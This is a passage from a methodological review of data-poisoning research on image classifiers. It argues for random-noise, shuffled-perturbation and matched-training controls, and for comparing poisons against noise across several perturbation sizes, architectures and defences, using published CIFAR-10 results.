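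Some apparent disagreements in this literature come from measuring different things. Zhu and colleagues fitted linear models to whole poisoned images and reached 78.49% accuracy on a poison designed to survive adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted them to the perturbations alone and reached 100% on what appears to be the same poison. Both results can be right, since the image content makes the perturbations harder to separate. Yu and colleagues first noticed the structure in t-SNE plots, which reduce many dimensions to two, but *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* warns that separable data can look inseparable in such a plot.

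### Checking a noise control for label information

A researcher can create class-wise noise by accident. Image datasets often come with one folder per class, and a program that draws a single noise array for each folder adds the same noise to every image in a class. On a ten-class dataset, a control with this error might score 10%, and a strong poison would then seem no better than noise.

A researcher can catch this error by training a small classifier to predict the labels from half of the control's perturbations, then testing it on the other half. If the noise is unrelated to the label, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 will be about 10%. The separate test half is essential because the classifier can memorise the noise it trains on, as described above. The check should be run with both a linear model and a small convolutional network, since a linear model would largely miss a shortcut like the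 rule-based one.

### A baseline to beat or a rival poison

One of the two ways researchers use class-wise random noise is as a baseline. In 2022, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues called random noises "necessary baselines" and included class-wise noise in their tables alongside the optimised poisons. On this view, anyone who spends hours optimising perturbations should show that they do more damage than ten random patterns, one per class. Optimised perturbations do not always meet this requirement. At an ℓ2 norm of 1, error-minimising perturbations reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 26.94%, while class-wise random noise reduced it to 18.45%.

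Other papers count class-wise noise as a poison. Tao and colleagues list P5 among their attacks, and Zhu and colleagues list class-wise random noise among the main methods for making data unlearnable. *SoK* has a separate category for shortcuts, which it defines as made without gradients, and class-wise noise fits that definition. If class-wise noise is a poison, an experiment that uses it as a control compares two poisons and doesn't measure the effect of random corruption.

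The second view is right about what the comparison can prove. In the table from Tao and colleagues, accuracy was 61.35% under P2 and 10.12% under P5. Using P5 as the noise control would give P2 an excess drop of about −51 points, as if its design made it less harmful than noise. P2 is a real poison, but a weaker one than a good shortcut. Sample-wise noise of that size usually leaves accuracy at about 90%, so P2's design probably lowered it by almost 30 points.

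The first view is right that cost matters, but a comparison of accuracy alone favours class-wise noise because it leaves out the ways in which such noise is fragile:

- Anyone with one poisoned image and its clean original can subtract one from the other and remove the pattern from the whole class, as Yu and colleagues point out.
- Removing ten directions restored accuracy to 90.37% for class-wise random noise, but left it at 13.03% for the rule-based poison and 14.74% for an error-maximising one.
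- When Tao and colleagues added fresh uniform noise during training, accuracy on P5 rose from 10.12% to 27.56%. On P3, which is also class-wise but crafted, it rose only from 9.40% to 10.52%.
- Its effect can vanish when the perturbation size is halved.

A crafted poison that only matches class-wise noise in an ordinary test can therefore still be the better choice for protecting images. But a paper has not justified the computation spent on optimising a poison unless it reports that the poison does more damage than class-wise noise or is more durable.

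Papers use the label "random noise" for both forms. Accuracy was 90.52% with Fowl and colleagues' random noise, but 10.03% in the "Random Noise" row of the 2023 paper by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. A reader who took the second figure as a measure of what corruption does would wrongly conclude that noise alone ruins a classifier.

### What each control isolates

Sample-wise and class-wise noise each differ from a crafted poison in several ways at once. Sample-wise noise, for example, lacks the poison's shapes, its link to the label and its fit to individual images. Shuffling the crafted perturbations separates these properties because it changes only which images carry them.

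Shuffling perturbations across the whole dataset gives each image a perturbation made for some other image, usually of another class, so the perturbation is no longer linked to the label. Shuffling within each class gives a ship, for example, a perturbation made for another ship, which preserves the link to the label and removes only the fit to the individual image.

| Perturbations in the control | What they share with the poison | What it means if the poison does more damage |
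|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise random noise | Size | The design adds to the harm from corruption |
| Class-wise random noise | Size and a link to the label | The poison is stronger than an arbitrary shortcut |
| Crafted, shuffled across the dataset | Size, shapes and frequencies | The harm depends on which images or labels the perturbations go with |
| Crafted, shuffled within each class | All of these and the link to the label | The harm depends on the fit to individual images |

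Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 94% on clean data, 90% with sample-wise noise, 85% with perturbations shuffled across the dataset, 25% with perturbations shuffled within each class, and 20% with the poison itself. Corruption of that size lowers the score by 4 points, and the shapes of the perturbations lower it by another 5. Restoring the link between perturbations and labels lowers it by 60, and matching each perturbation to its own image lowers it by the last 5. A researcher with these results would know that the poison is mainly a shortcut and that tailoring it to each image adds little.

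Nobody seems to have published a poisoning experiment that uses shuffled perturbations as a training control, so this control is only a suggestion for now. The closest published tests move perturbations only after training. Wu and colleagues did this with their single-pixel poison. Zhu and colleagues also moved perturbations to other images, and concluded that the poisons are strong features that dominate the images. These tests show what a network learned from the intact poison, but not how much it would have learned if the perturbations had been shuffled before training.

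The linear results suggest that, because error-minimising perturbations predict the label perfectly on their own, shuffling them within each class should leave most of the damage and shuffling them across the dataset should remove most of it. The outcome for error-maximising perturbations is harder to predict. Shuffling them across the dataset puts traces of frogs and trucks on images of every class, and a network might learn to ignore features it needs for clean images. The difference in accuracy between this control and random noise of the same size would measure that effect.

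Two details of the procedure can spoil the control:

- A shuffle across the dataset should allow an image to receive a perturbation from its own class, which happens about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. If the researcher forbids this, a perturbation made for a frog never appears on a frog. It then rules out one label, and the control carries information again.
- Neither shuffle does the same thing to a class-wise poison as to a sample-wise one. Shuffling within a class changes nothing, because the perturbations are identical. Shuffling across the dataset gives each image one of the ten patterns at random, which removes the shortcut and makes a good control.

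## Comparing poison and noise at several sizes

A poison that does far more damage than random noise at one size may do no more damage than noise at a quarter of that size, and the ranking of two poisons can reverse when the size limit doubles. A noise control at one size allows a comparison only at that size, so researchers need to plot accuracy against size for both the poison and the noise to find the sizes at which the poison does more damage.

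### Where the curves start and end

Both curves start at the clean-data accuracy, because a perturbation of size zero leaves every image unchanged. Saving an image can also erase tiny perturbations, because ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. The smallest ℓ∞ size worth testing is therefore one step, or 1/255.

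At the other end of the size range, corner noise at ε = 1, the full pixel range, destroys the picture. It pushes every pixel value to one end of the range or beyond, so after clipping each value is 0 or 255 at random. A model trained on such images scores about 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. A poisoner needs only half that size to erase a picture, because changes of up to 127.5 steps can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

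Some gap between the curves can remain even at ε = 1. A poisoner with no limit could replace every ship with a frog, and make similar swaps for the other classes, so that the model got nearly every clean image wrong. But noise alone would reduce accuracy to 10%, so the excess drop could be at most 10 points. At moderate sizes, where noise leaves accuracy near 90%, the excess drop can be close to 90 points.

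An excess drop near zero can therefore mean that the poison is too faint to work, or that the poison and the noise are both so large that little accuracy is left to lose. Readers can usually tell which from the accuracies, but only a test at another size can show whether the poison would do better there.

### Plotting and reading the curves

The horizontal axis shows ε, doubling at each step, for example from 1/255 to 64/255, and the vertical axis shows clean test accuracy. Researchers should craft the poison again for each ε, because a perturbation optimised for 16/255 and shrunk to 4/255 may be weaker than one optimised for 4/255. For corner noise, they can draw one set of random signs per run and multiply it by each ε, so that the noise differs only in size from one point to the next.

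The vertical distance between the curves is the excess drop at that size. The horizontal distance shows how much larger the noise must be to do the same harm. For a poison of size ε, the equivalent noise size is the ε* at which

> A_noise(ε*) = A_poison(ε)

For example, if a poison at 8/255 and noise at 32/255 both left a model with 80% accuracy, the noise would have to be four times as large as the poison to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

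To find ε*, a researcher doubles the noise until accuracy falls below that of the poisoned model, interpolates between the last two sizes, and trains another model at the estimated size as a check. The error in the estimate is roughly the error in accuracy divided by the slope of the noise curve, so the estimate is imprecise where the curve is flat. An accuracy error of 0.2 points shifts the estimate by 0.2/255 if each extra 1/255 of noise lowers accuracy by 1 point, but by 2/255 if it lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points.

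Some poisons have no equivalent noise size. Noise that is independent of the label can't reliably lower a model's accuracy below 10% on CIFAR-10, however large the noise is, so it can't match the error-maximising poison that reduced accuracy to 6.25%.

Testing seven sizes, with five runs each for the poison and the noise, requires training 70 models. One run of each per size is enough for a first look, and researchers can then repeat runs only at sizes where either curve is steep.

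### A verdict that reverses

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six kinds of perturbation, at ℓ2 sizes of 0.5 and 1. The six included autoregressive perturbations, which are their own rule-based poison, and block patterns, which are grids of random colours with one grid per class. Training on clean data gave 93.62% accuracy.

| Perturbation | Accuracy at size 0.5 (%) | Accuracy at size 1 (%) |
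|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 14.28 | 11.75 |
| Error-maximising | 25.04 | 16.84 |
| Class-wise, 16 blocks | 47.35 | 15.75 |
| Error-minimising | 48.07 | 26.94 |
| Class-wise, four blocks | 57.48 | 20.75 |
| Class-wise random noise | 93.76 | 18.45 |

At size 1, class-wise random noise did 8.49 points more damage than the error-minimising poison. At size 0.5 it did no damage at all, and the error-minimising poison was ahead by 45.69 points. A paper that tested only the larger size could conclude that optimising the perturbations was a waste of computation, while one that tested only the smaller size could conclude that class-wise noise is harmless. (One table in the paper swaps the scores of the two optimised poisons at size 1, but two other tables and the text support the order given here.)

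The reversal also appeared when the researchers repeated the test with three other training recipes: Cutout, which blanks out part of each image; CutMix, which pastes in part of another image; and Mixup, which blends two images. Across all four recipes, accuracy with class-wise noise was at least 91.80% at size 0.5 and at most 23.64% at size 1.

At size 1, class-wise noise may still be close to the point where it stops working. Over nine combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule, accuracy with the noise averaged 33.39% with a spread of ±31.24 points, compared with 12.23% and ±1.22 for the autoregressive poison. The noise probably worked in most set-ups and failed in a few. For example, seven scores near 17% and two near 90% would give about the same average and spread.

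A rough calculation suggests why halving the size matters so much. At size 1, where a pattern shifts an image by about four standard deviations, a simple classifier that matches each image to the closest of the ten patterns would pick the right one about 98% of the time. At size 0.5, it would do so only about 67% of the time, so a network would need the content of the pictures to classify the rest. A trained network could separate the patterns better than this classifier, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

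The autoregressive poison avoids this problem. Each class has a filter that outputs zero on that class's perturbations, and halving the perturbations does not change this. The filters also output zero on uniform areas of a picture, so a network can recognise a faint pattern there as easily as a strong one. Rounding must eventually interfere as the perturbations shrink, since the typical change at size 0.5 is already only 2.3/255.

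All the random noise in these experiments is class-wise, so the table has no noise control, but one can be estimated from sample-wise uniform noise. At 8/255, this noise has an ℓ2 norm of 1.00 and leaves accuracy at about 90%, and noise half as large should do no more harm. The autoregressive poison's excess drop is therefore about 78 points at size 1 and between 76 and 79 points at size 0.5.

### Published curves with few noise scores

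Several papers report a poison's accuracy at more than one size, but the four below each give at most one noise score for comparison.

| Poison | Data | ε | Accuracy (%) | Noise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment, March 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 4, 8, 16/255 | 68.15, 55.34, 43.14 | At 8/255 only |
| Error-maximising, June 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 4, 8/255 | 40.14, 6.25 | At 8/255 only |
| DeepConfuse | MNIST | 0 to 0.3 | Sudden drop past 0.15 | None |
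| FUSE | CIFAR-10 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32/255 | 11.00, 10.43, 9.41, 9.36, 8.53 | None |

A noise score at one size also limits how much harm to expect from noise at smaller sizes. Both 2021 papers report 90.52% accuracy with noise at 8/255, so accuracy with noise at 4/255 should fall between that and the clean score. The excess drop at 4/255 is then 22 to 25 points for gradient alignment and 50 to 54 points for the error-maximising poison. The 8/255 score gives no such limit for gradient alignment at 16/255, because noise could do more harm at the larger size.

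The ranking of crafted poisons can also change with perturbation size. In their March paper, Fowl and colleagues tested a second version of gradient alignment, which estimates the target gradient instead of calculating it from the whole training set. They trained five architectures on data poisoned with each version. For all five, the original did more damage at 4/255 and the second version did more at 16/255. A ResNet-18's accuracy with the second version was 74.11% at 4/255, about 6 points higher than with the original, and 29.62% at 16/255, over 13 points lower.

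Strong poisons are easier to compare at small sizes. Fowl and colleagues compared their main error-maximising poison with a variant that pushes all images of a class towards one other class. At 8/255, the main poison left 6.25% accuracy and the variant left 7.25%, both too low to show much about which design is better. At 4/255, the variant was clearly stronger, leaving 23.79% compared with 40.14% for the main poison. On ImageNet, the variant was far stronger at both sizes, leaving 3.57% at 4/255 compared with 45.07% for the main poison.

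Feng and colleagues increased DeepConfuse's perturbation limit on MNIST in steps of 0.05, so the sudden drop in accuracy falls somewhere between 0.15 and 0.20. Testing the same method on either side of the drop would lead to opposite conclusions. Without scores for random noise, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from corruption, but the handwritten digits are high in contrast, so noise of 0.2 would probably leave them easy to read.

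FUSE has the opposite problem, because its curve is almost flat. Cai and colleagues increased the limit sixteenfold, and accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points. The poison already works at 2/255, the smallest size they tested, so the curve doesn't show where it stops working. FUSE is a class-wise method, and at 2/255 its ℓ2 norm can be at most 0.43. At that size it reduced accuracy to 11.00%, whereas class-wise random noise with a slightly larger norm of 0.5 did not reduce accuracy. The two results come from different papers, but differences in training set-up are very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 points.

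Once a poison has done most of its damage, increasing its size often adds little. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) tested poisons on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. With ordinary training, the error-minimising poison reduced accuracy to 16.84%, compared with the 19.9% Huang and colleagues reported at 8/255. The error-maximising poison reduced it to 11.29%, which is higher than the 6.25% reported for 8/255, so differences in crafting and training evidently mattered more here than doubling the size.

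### Noise at 16/255 and above

Nobody seems to have published poisoning experiments with fixed sample-wise noise at 16/255 or 32/255. The nearest figures come from research on robustness to noise, where *ReduNet* (2021) reports a ResNet-18's accuracy after training on images, apparently from CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise at five strengths. The middle columns below give the corner and uniform noise with the same standard deviation.

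| Standard deviation | Corner noise | Uniform noise | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10/255 | 18/255 | 91.2 |
| 0.06 | 15/255 | 26/255 | 89.7 |
| 0.08 | 20/255 | 35/255 | 87.6 |
| 0.09 | 23/255 | 40/255 | 86.7 |
| 0.10 | 26/255 | 44/255 | 85.7 |

If these scores are for clean test images, corner noise would leave about 89% accuracy at 16/255 and, if the trend continues, roughly 83% at 32/255. Gradient alignment left 43.14% at 16/255, which would be about 46 points lower than noise. The gap was 35 points at 8/255, so the poison's advantage over noise was apparently still growing.

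The same figures give a rough estimate of how much noise would do as much harm as TensorClog, the weaker poison in the March 2021 experiment. TensorClog left 84.24% accuracy at 8/255. Near the end of the table, accuracy under noise falls by about 1 point for every 0.01 of standard deviation, so it would reach 84.24% at a standard deviation of about 0.115. That is between three and four times the standard deviation of corner noise at 8/255, which is 0.031. The estimate combines two training set-ups, and a reliable one would require measuring the effects of noise and poison in the same set-up.

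Each noise curve applies to only one kind of noise. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* also tested salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Changing a fifth of the pixels lowered accuracy on clean images only from roughly 93% without noise to about 91%. The largest change this noise makes to an image is close to the full pixel range, and the noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 14, eight times that of corner noise at 8/255. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a similar norm, about 17 before clipping, but lowered accuracy noticeably more. A likely reason is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves four-fifths of the pixels intact, and a network can learn to ignore isolated black and white dots.

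Networks trained on large photographs can tolerate even stronger noise. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) cites an ImageNet network that Ford and colleagues trained with Gaussian noise. It still scored 74.2% on clean images. The standard deviation of the noise varied between 0 and 0.4 (102/255), so training also included many images with little noise, and the network is not a matched control.

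### Image resolution

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values for a perturbation to change, 49 times as many as a 32×32 one. At an ε of 8/255, corner noise therefore has seven times the ℓ2 norm on the larger image, 12.2 compared with 1.74.

The extra pixels help a network ignore noise. Each pixel of the small image corresponds to a 7×7 block in the large one, and averaging independent noise over that block divides its standard deviation by seven. For broad shapes, noise at 8/255 on the large image is therefore about as disruptive as noise at 1.1/255 on the small one. Textures finer than the block don't benefit from this averaging.

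A poisoner can use the extra pixels in a larger image to do more harm. In the linear model, the ratio of an aligned perturbation's effect to that of random noise grows with the square root of the number of values, from about 55 at 32×32 to 388 at 224×224. The gap between the poison and noise curves should therefore widen at higher resolutions, although the linear model doesn't predict by how much in a real network.

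Researchers haven't agreed on how to adjust the limit for image size. Zhang and colleagues used 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels. RobustBench halves the limit to 4/255 for ImageNet. Feng and colleagues raised it for larger images, from 0.032 on CIFAR-10 to 0.1 on 224×224 photographs, so the largest perturbation allowed on a photograph has about 22 times the ℓ2 norm of the largest allowed on a CIFAR-10 image.

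Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set ℓ2 limits of 3 for STL-10 and 1 for CIFAR-10, which keep the typical change per value the same. Under these limits, the autoregressive poison did almost equal damage, reducing accuracy to 11.65% on STL-10 and 11.75% on CIFAR-10. But class-wise noise was far weaker on STL-10, so equal changes per value don't guarantee equal harm. The difference could come from STL-10's higher resolution or its smaller training set. To separate the two, a researcher could shrink one set of photographs to several resolutions and measure the poison and noise curves at each.

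### One size for every attack

Results can also depend heavily on perturbation size in targeted attacks and backdoors. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) rebuilt four such attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with settings close to those in the original papers, then repeated them with perturbations limited to 8/255. The success rate is the percentage of 100 trials in which the attack produced the intended mistake.

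| Attack | Original limit | Success (%) | Success at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | None, but a penalty on the ℓ2 norm | 92 | 7 |
| Convex polytope | 25.5/255 | 88 | 80 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 16/255 | 86 | 10 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 16/255 | 69 | 59 |

Feature collision went from the most successful attack to the least. It makes the poisoned images resemble the target image in the network's feature space, and without a firm limit on the changes, it could distort them beyond recognition. Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced its ℓ2 penalty with an ℓ∞ limit, and the change of norm may have contributed to its drop in ranking.

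Among the other attacks, the clean-label backdoor clearly depended on size. The falls of 8 and 10 points for the convex polytope and hidden-trigger attacks are each only about one and a half standard errors and could be chance. The paper is also inconsistent about the hidden-trigger attack, since its appendix says the original limit was already 8/255.

The researchers concluded that a fair comparison requires the same limit on the size of changes, so they set it to 8/255 for every attack in their benchmark. This prevents an attack from ranking higher just because it makes larger changes, but the ranking applies only to that limit.

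Comparisons of availability poisons still mix size limits. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* uses the original papers' limits for seven earlier poisons, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for five and an ℓ2 limit of 1 for the other two. The first five can have ℓ2 norms of up to 1.74, so they may make larger changes overall than the other two. Plotting accuracy against the measured ℓ2 norm, at several sizes for each poison, would show whether the stronger poisons work better because their changes are larger.

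## Crafting, training and scoring on equal terms

Comparing a poison with noise of the same size can still be unfair. A poorly optimised poison may do no more damage than noise. If the researcher trains the two models differently, one may score higher for reasons unrelated to the perturbations. The result also depends on when the researcher measures accuracy, the victim's model and defences, and how many times the researcher repeats the experiment.

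### Badly crafted poisons

Two groups reached opposite conclusions about error-maximising perturbations in 2021. In January, Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made with 20 steps of PGD did about as little damage as sample-wise random noise. In June, Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%.

The number of steps has a large effect. The table gives final accuracies from Fowl and colleagues' own tests and from *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, in which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues rebuilt a version that pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class.

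| PGD steps | Fowl and colleagues (%) | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | | 61.84 |
| 50 | 16.53 | |
| 100 | 9.87 | 11.59 |
| 250 | 6.25 | 8.15 |

But too few steps can't fully explain the January result. Even the 10-step poison did far more damage than sample-wise noise, which usually leaves accuracy at about 90%. Fowl and colleagues also tried a single large gradient step, which left accuracy at 76.35%. On these figures, 20 steps should have done clearly more harm than noise. The random starting point of the optimisation may partly explain the disagreement. Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations, which raise the loss without aiming at a particular class, were much weaker from some starting points than from others. The scores they published for these perturbations come from one of their better poisoned datasets. Neither paper isolates the cause.

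Other crafting choices can make a strong method look weak. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one from research on adversarial examples, the poison left accuracy at 48.40%. An objective aimed at the network's internal features left it at 83.26%, only 7 points below random noise. The standard method left it at 18.53% with a VGG19 network as the surrogate. Fowl and colleagues had found in their March 2021 paper that gradient alignment also depends on how much data the poisoner has. A poison crafted with 5% of CIFAR-10 left accuracy at 74.64%, while one crafted with the whole dataset left it at 46.66%.

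Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that it can be misleading to judge a poison by whether its images fool networks already trained on clean data, though this check might seem quicker than training a network on the poison. Their 250-step poison fooled four such networks 91.70% of the time on average. Another poison, which combined colour remapping with small spatial distortions and additive changes, fooled them 91.13% of the time, but a ResNet-18 trained on it still scored 80.00%.

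A researcher should keep adding optimisation steps when crafting the poison until the victim's accuracy stops falling, and should try several starting points. Noise has no settings to optimise, so all this effort goes into the poison, which is fair because the experiment is meant to measure what good design can add. But if the researcher makes several poisoned datasets and picks the one with the lowest test accuracy, that score is partly luck. Training new models on the chosen dataset, and reporting only their scores, removes the luck that came from training.

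### One training procedure for all the models

The two 2021 papers by Fowl and colleagues report the same noise score, 90.52%, but different clean scores, 93.16% in March and 94.56% in June. The drop from noise is therefore 2.64 points in the March paper and 4.04 in the June paper. Both papers also report the same score for TensorClog, 84.24%.

The papers describe different training procedures. In the June paper, the victims trained for 100 passes through the data, with three cuts to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The March paper used two procedures, the researchers' own and one from a public repository, which ran for 50 passes with a gradually falling learning rate. Its appendix says the noise comparison used the researchers' own procedure. The clean score of 93.16 ± 0.08 appears in the results for both.

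It is unclear whether the two models behind the 4.04-point noise drop were trained the same way. If they weren't, some of the drop may come from the difference in training. The two noise drops differ by 1.40 points. That hardly matters for a poison that lowers accuracy to 6.25%, but it is as large as the entire effect of some weak poisons, such as Transferable Unlearnable Examples, which lowered a pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.38 points.

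The same scores also appear in papers from different research groups. *When Priors Backfire* compares several poisons on four architectures trained from scratch, and reports scores of 16.42%, 13.45%, 16.93% and 14.71% for the error-minimising poison. Huang and colleagues reported the same four scores in 2021 for the class-wise form of that poison on the same architectures. The new poison in *When Priors Backfire* scored between 10.01% and 10.18%. Its lead of 3 to 7 points could partly reflect a difference in how the models were trained.

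Training procedures vary enough for this to matter. Among the papers cited so far, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ranges from 91.45% in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* to 95.12% in the work of Zhang and colleagues. That gap of 3.67 points is larger than the March noise drop. Scores for rebuilt poisons vary even more. An error-maximising poison left 6.25% in the original paper and 8.15% when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues crafted it again, but 29.85% in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*

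To avoid this problem, researchers should train the clean, noise and poison models themselves with the same code. They should also use the same number of passes, batch size, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and augmentation, chosen in advance, unless they tune a setting separately for each kind of data with the same number of attempts. Settings tuned only on clean data could favour the clean model and inflate the noise drop.

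### Peak and final accuracy

Most papers report accuracy at the end of training, but a victim can stop earlier. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of 25 poisons for 100 epochs and compared the highest clean test accuracy during training with the final accuracy.

| Perturbation | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, 10 steps | 83.43 | 61.84 |
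| Class-wise random noise | 66.58 | 11.64 |
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Error-maximising, 100 steps | 45.02 | 11.59 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| Class-wise, four random patches | 24.51 | 11.45 |

Class-wise noise, the 100-step poison and the four-patch pattern give final accuracies within 0.2 points of one another, but their peak accuracies differ by as much as 42 points. Optimising for 250 steps instead of 100 gives a lower final accuracy but a higher peak, so whether the longer optimisation is better depends on the measure used.

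Peaks occur because a network can learn useful features of the pictures before it learns to rely on the perturbations. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that poisons tended to have lower peaks when the training loss fell below 0.5 sooner. A convolutional network learns large patches of colour easily, so it has little time to learn anything else. With the 250-step poison, the victim reached its peak after only eight passes.

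Many practitioners routinely keep the version of a model that does best on held-out images, so a victim can benefit from stopping early without suspecting a poison. This works only if those images are clean, because images held out from the poisoned dataset contain the same shortcut. A set of 100 clean images is enough to reveal a fall in accuracy from about 57% to 8%, since the standard error at 57% is about 5 points.

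Researchers should report peak and final accuracy for both the noise control and the poison. If sample-wise noise leaves about 90% on both measures, the 250-step poison's excess drop over noise is about 82 points in final accuracy but only 33 in peak accuracy. Peak accuracy is also slightly inflated by chance because it is the highest of 100 measurements. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the stopping point with one set of clean images and measuring accuracy on another.

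Peak accuracy also depends on the training procedure. Huang and colleagues reported that error-minimising perturbations kept accuracy below 23% throughout training, while the versions that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues crafted peaked at about 33%. Huang and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.025 and trained for 60 passes through the training data, while the later work started with a rate of 0.1 and trained for 100 passes.

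*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* argues that test accuracy alone can't explain why a poison works, and proposes a measure called unlearnable distance. This is the average number of parameters that strongly affect the training loss in the poisoned model, divided by the average number in a clean model. A score well below 1 suggests little learning took place. On CIFAR-10, error-minimising perturbations scored 0.187 and error-maximising ones scored 1.639. Unlearnable distance needs a noise control as much as accuracy does, because any perturbation of the same size might change the number of these parameters.

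### Other architectures

The result of comparing a poison with noise can depend on the network. In their paper on autoregressive perturbations, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained seven architectures on versions of CIFAR-10 with perturbations of ℓ2 size 1. Six of them rely on convolutional filters, while the seventh, ViT, is a transformer that divides an image into patches.

| Architecture | Class-wise random noise (%) | Error-maximising (%) | Autoregressive (%) |
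|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 18.45 | 16.84 | 11.75 |
| VGG-19 | 81.98 | 20.34 | 12.35 |
| GoogLeNet | 12.53 | 15.31 | 9.24 |
| MobileNet | 46.61 | 15.38 | 15.17 |
| EfficientNet | 86.89 | 16.21 | 13.47 |
| DenseNet | 9.96 | 18.02 | 14.90 |
| ViT | 74.47 | 41.70 | 19.66 |

The random patterns did more damage than either crafted poison on DenseNet but very little on EfficientNet. The autoregressive poison left accuracy between 9.24% and 19.66% on every network, so its main advantage over class-wise noise is that it works more reliably. Class-wise patterns made of 16 coloured blocks are equally random and left accuracy between 12.97% and 25.49%. The unreliability therefore seems to come from the fine grain of pixel-level noise, and the block patterns are a harder baseline to beat.

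A score for class-wise noise may not be repeatable, even on the same kind of network. Tao and colleagues found that their class-wise noise had no effect on a DenseNet-121, but a DenseNet scored 9.96% here. The two experiments used different noise distributions and training procedures.

The comparison also gives no clean scores for the six other architectures. Transformers trained from scratch on small datasets often do worse than convolutional networks, so 74.47% might be close to what this ViT would score on clean images. In their June 2021 paper, Fowl and colleagues reported clean scores for all five architectures they tested but a noise score only for the ResNet-18, so how much noise lowers accuracy is unknown for the other four.

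### Augmentation and image processing

Victims often alter images during training, and some alterations weaken poisons. Huang and colleagues tested four kinds of augmentation on their error-minimising perturbations. One, Fast AutoAugment, applies a fixed set of changes such as rotation and altered contrast.

| Augmentation | Sample-wise (%) | Class-wise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 19.30 | 14.62 |
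| CutMix | 22.40 | 16.19 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.70 | 22.89 |
| Mixup | 58.51 | 17.63 |

Mixup may work well against sample-wise perturbations because each blended image mixes two of them, and the mixture differs for every pair. However, it is less effective against other sample-wise poisons. Fowl and colleagues found that Mixup raised accuracy to only 15.86% on their class-targeted error-maximising poison.

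Augmentation also affects models trained on clean or noisy images, so each defence needs its own controls. In March 2021, Fowl and colleagues blurred the poisoned images during training, hoping to weaken gradient alignment, and accuracy fell from 44.82% to 24.26%. The blur may have strengthened the poison, or it may have removed so much detail that any model would have done badly on sharp test images. Training a model on blurred clean images would distinguish between these explanations.

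*When Priors Backfire* includes a clean control for JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. At the lowest quality setting, a pretrained ResNet-18 scored 73.95% after training on compressed clean images. It scored slightly higher with three earlier poisons, between 74.46% and 75.33%, so they did no damage beyond that of compression. Comparing those scores with the uncompressed clean score of 84.10% would wrongly attribute about 9 points of damage to the poisons. With the paper's own poison, the score at that setting was 68.08%, so its remaining effect is about 6 points. Training a model on compressed noisy images would show how much of that effect is due to the poison's design.

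### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is among the most effective defences against poisons with a size limit. Before each update, the victim perturbs the current images to raise the model's loss, then trains the model on the perturbed versions. A clean image lies close to its poisoned copy, and a model that relies on the poison tends to misclassify the clean image. Perturbing the poisoned copy to raise the loss can therefore undo the poison.

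Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this defence on poisons of ℓ2 size 1 and varied the radius, the largest perturbation the victim can add during training.

| Training data | Radius 0.125 (%) | Radius 0.25 (%) | Radius 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.07 | 84.75 | 81.19 |
| Class-wise random noise | 86.31 | 84.17 | 80.11 |
| Error-maximising | 33.30 | 72.27 | 81.15 |
| Autoregressive | 33.22 | 57.08 | 81.27 |

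At radius 0.125, the autoregressive poison still did 53 points more damage than class-wise noise. At radius 0.5, the model trained on the autoregressive poison scored as well as the one trained on clean data.

Comparing a defended model with an undefended one would hide this result. With the autoregressive poison at radius 0.5, accuracy was 12 points below the 93.62% from ordinary training on clean data, but all of that loss comes from adversarial training. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison, between about 85% for adversarial training on their poison and 94.95% for ordinary training on clean data. They acknowledged that adversarial training generally lowers accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the 10-point gap came from the poison.

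Accuracy fell to 79% when the poison's limit was raised to 24/255 and the adversarial perturbations stayed at 8/255. Noise of that size can also do damage, since figures from ordinary training suggest that corner noise of about 23/255 leaves accuracy near 87%, several points below a typical clean score. An adversarially trained noise control at 24/255 would separate the poison's effect from that of equally large noise.

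*Robust Unlearnable Examples* designed a poison to withstand adversarial training. Error-minimising perturbations lower the ordinary training loss, but adversarial perturbations can raise it again, so the model can keep learning. The robust version is therefore optimised to keep the loss low even after the victim adds the most harmful perturbation within its limit. A fair control for this poison would combine random noise with the same adversarial training.

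### Pretrained and multi-task models

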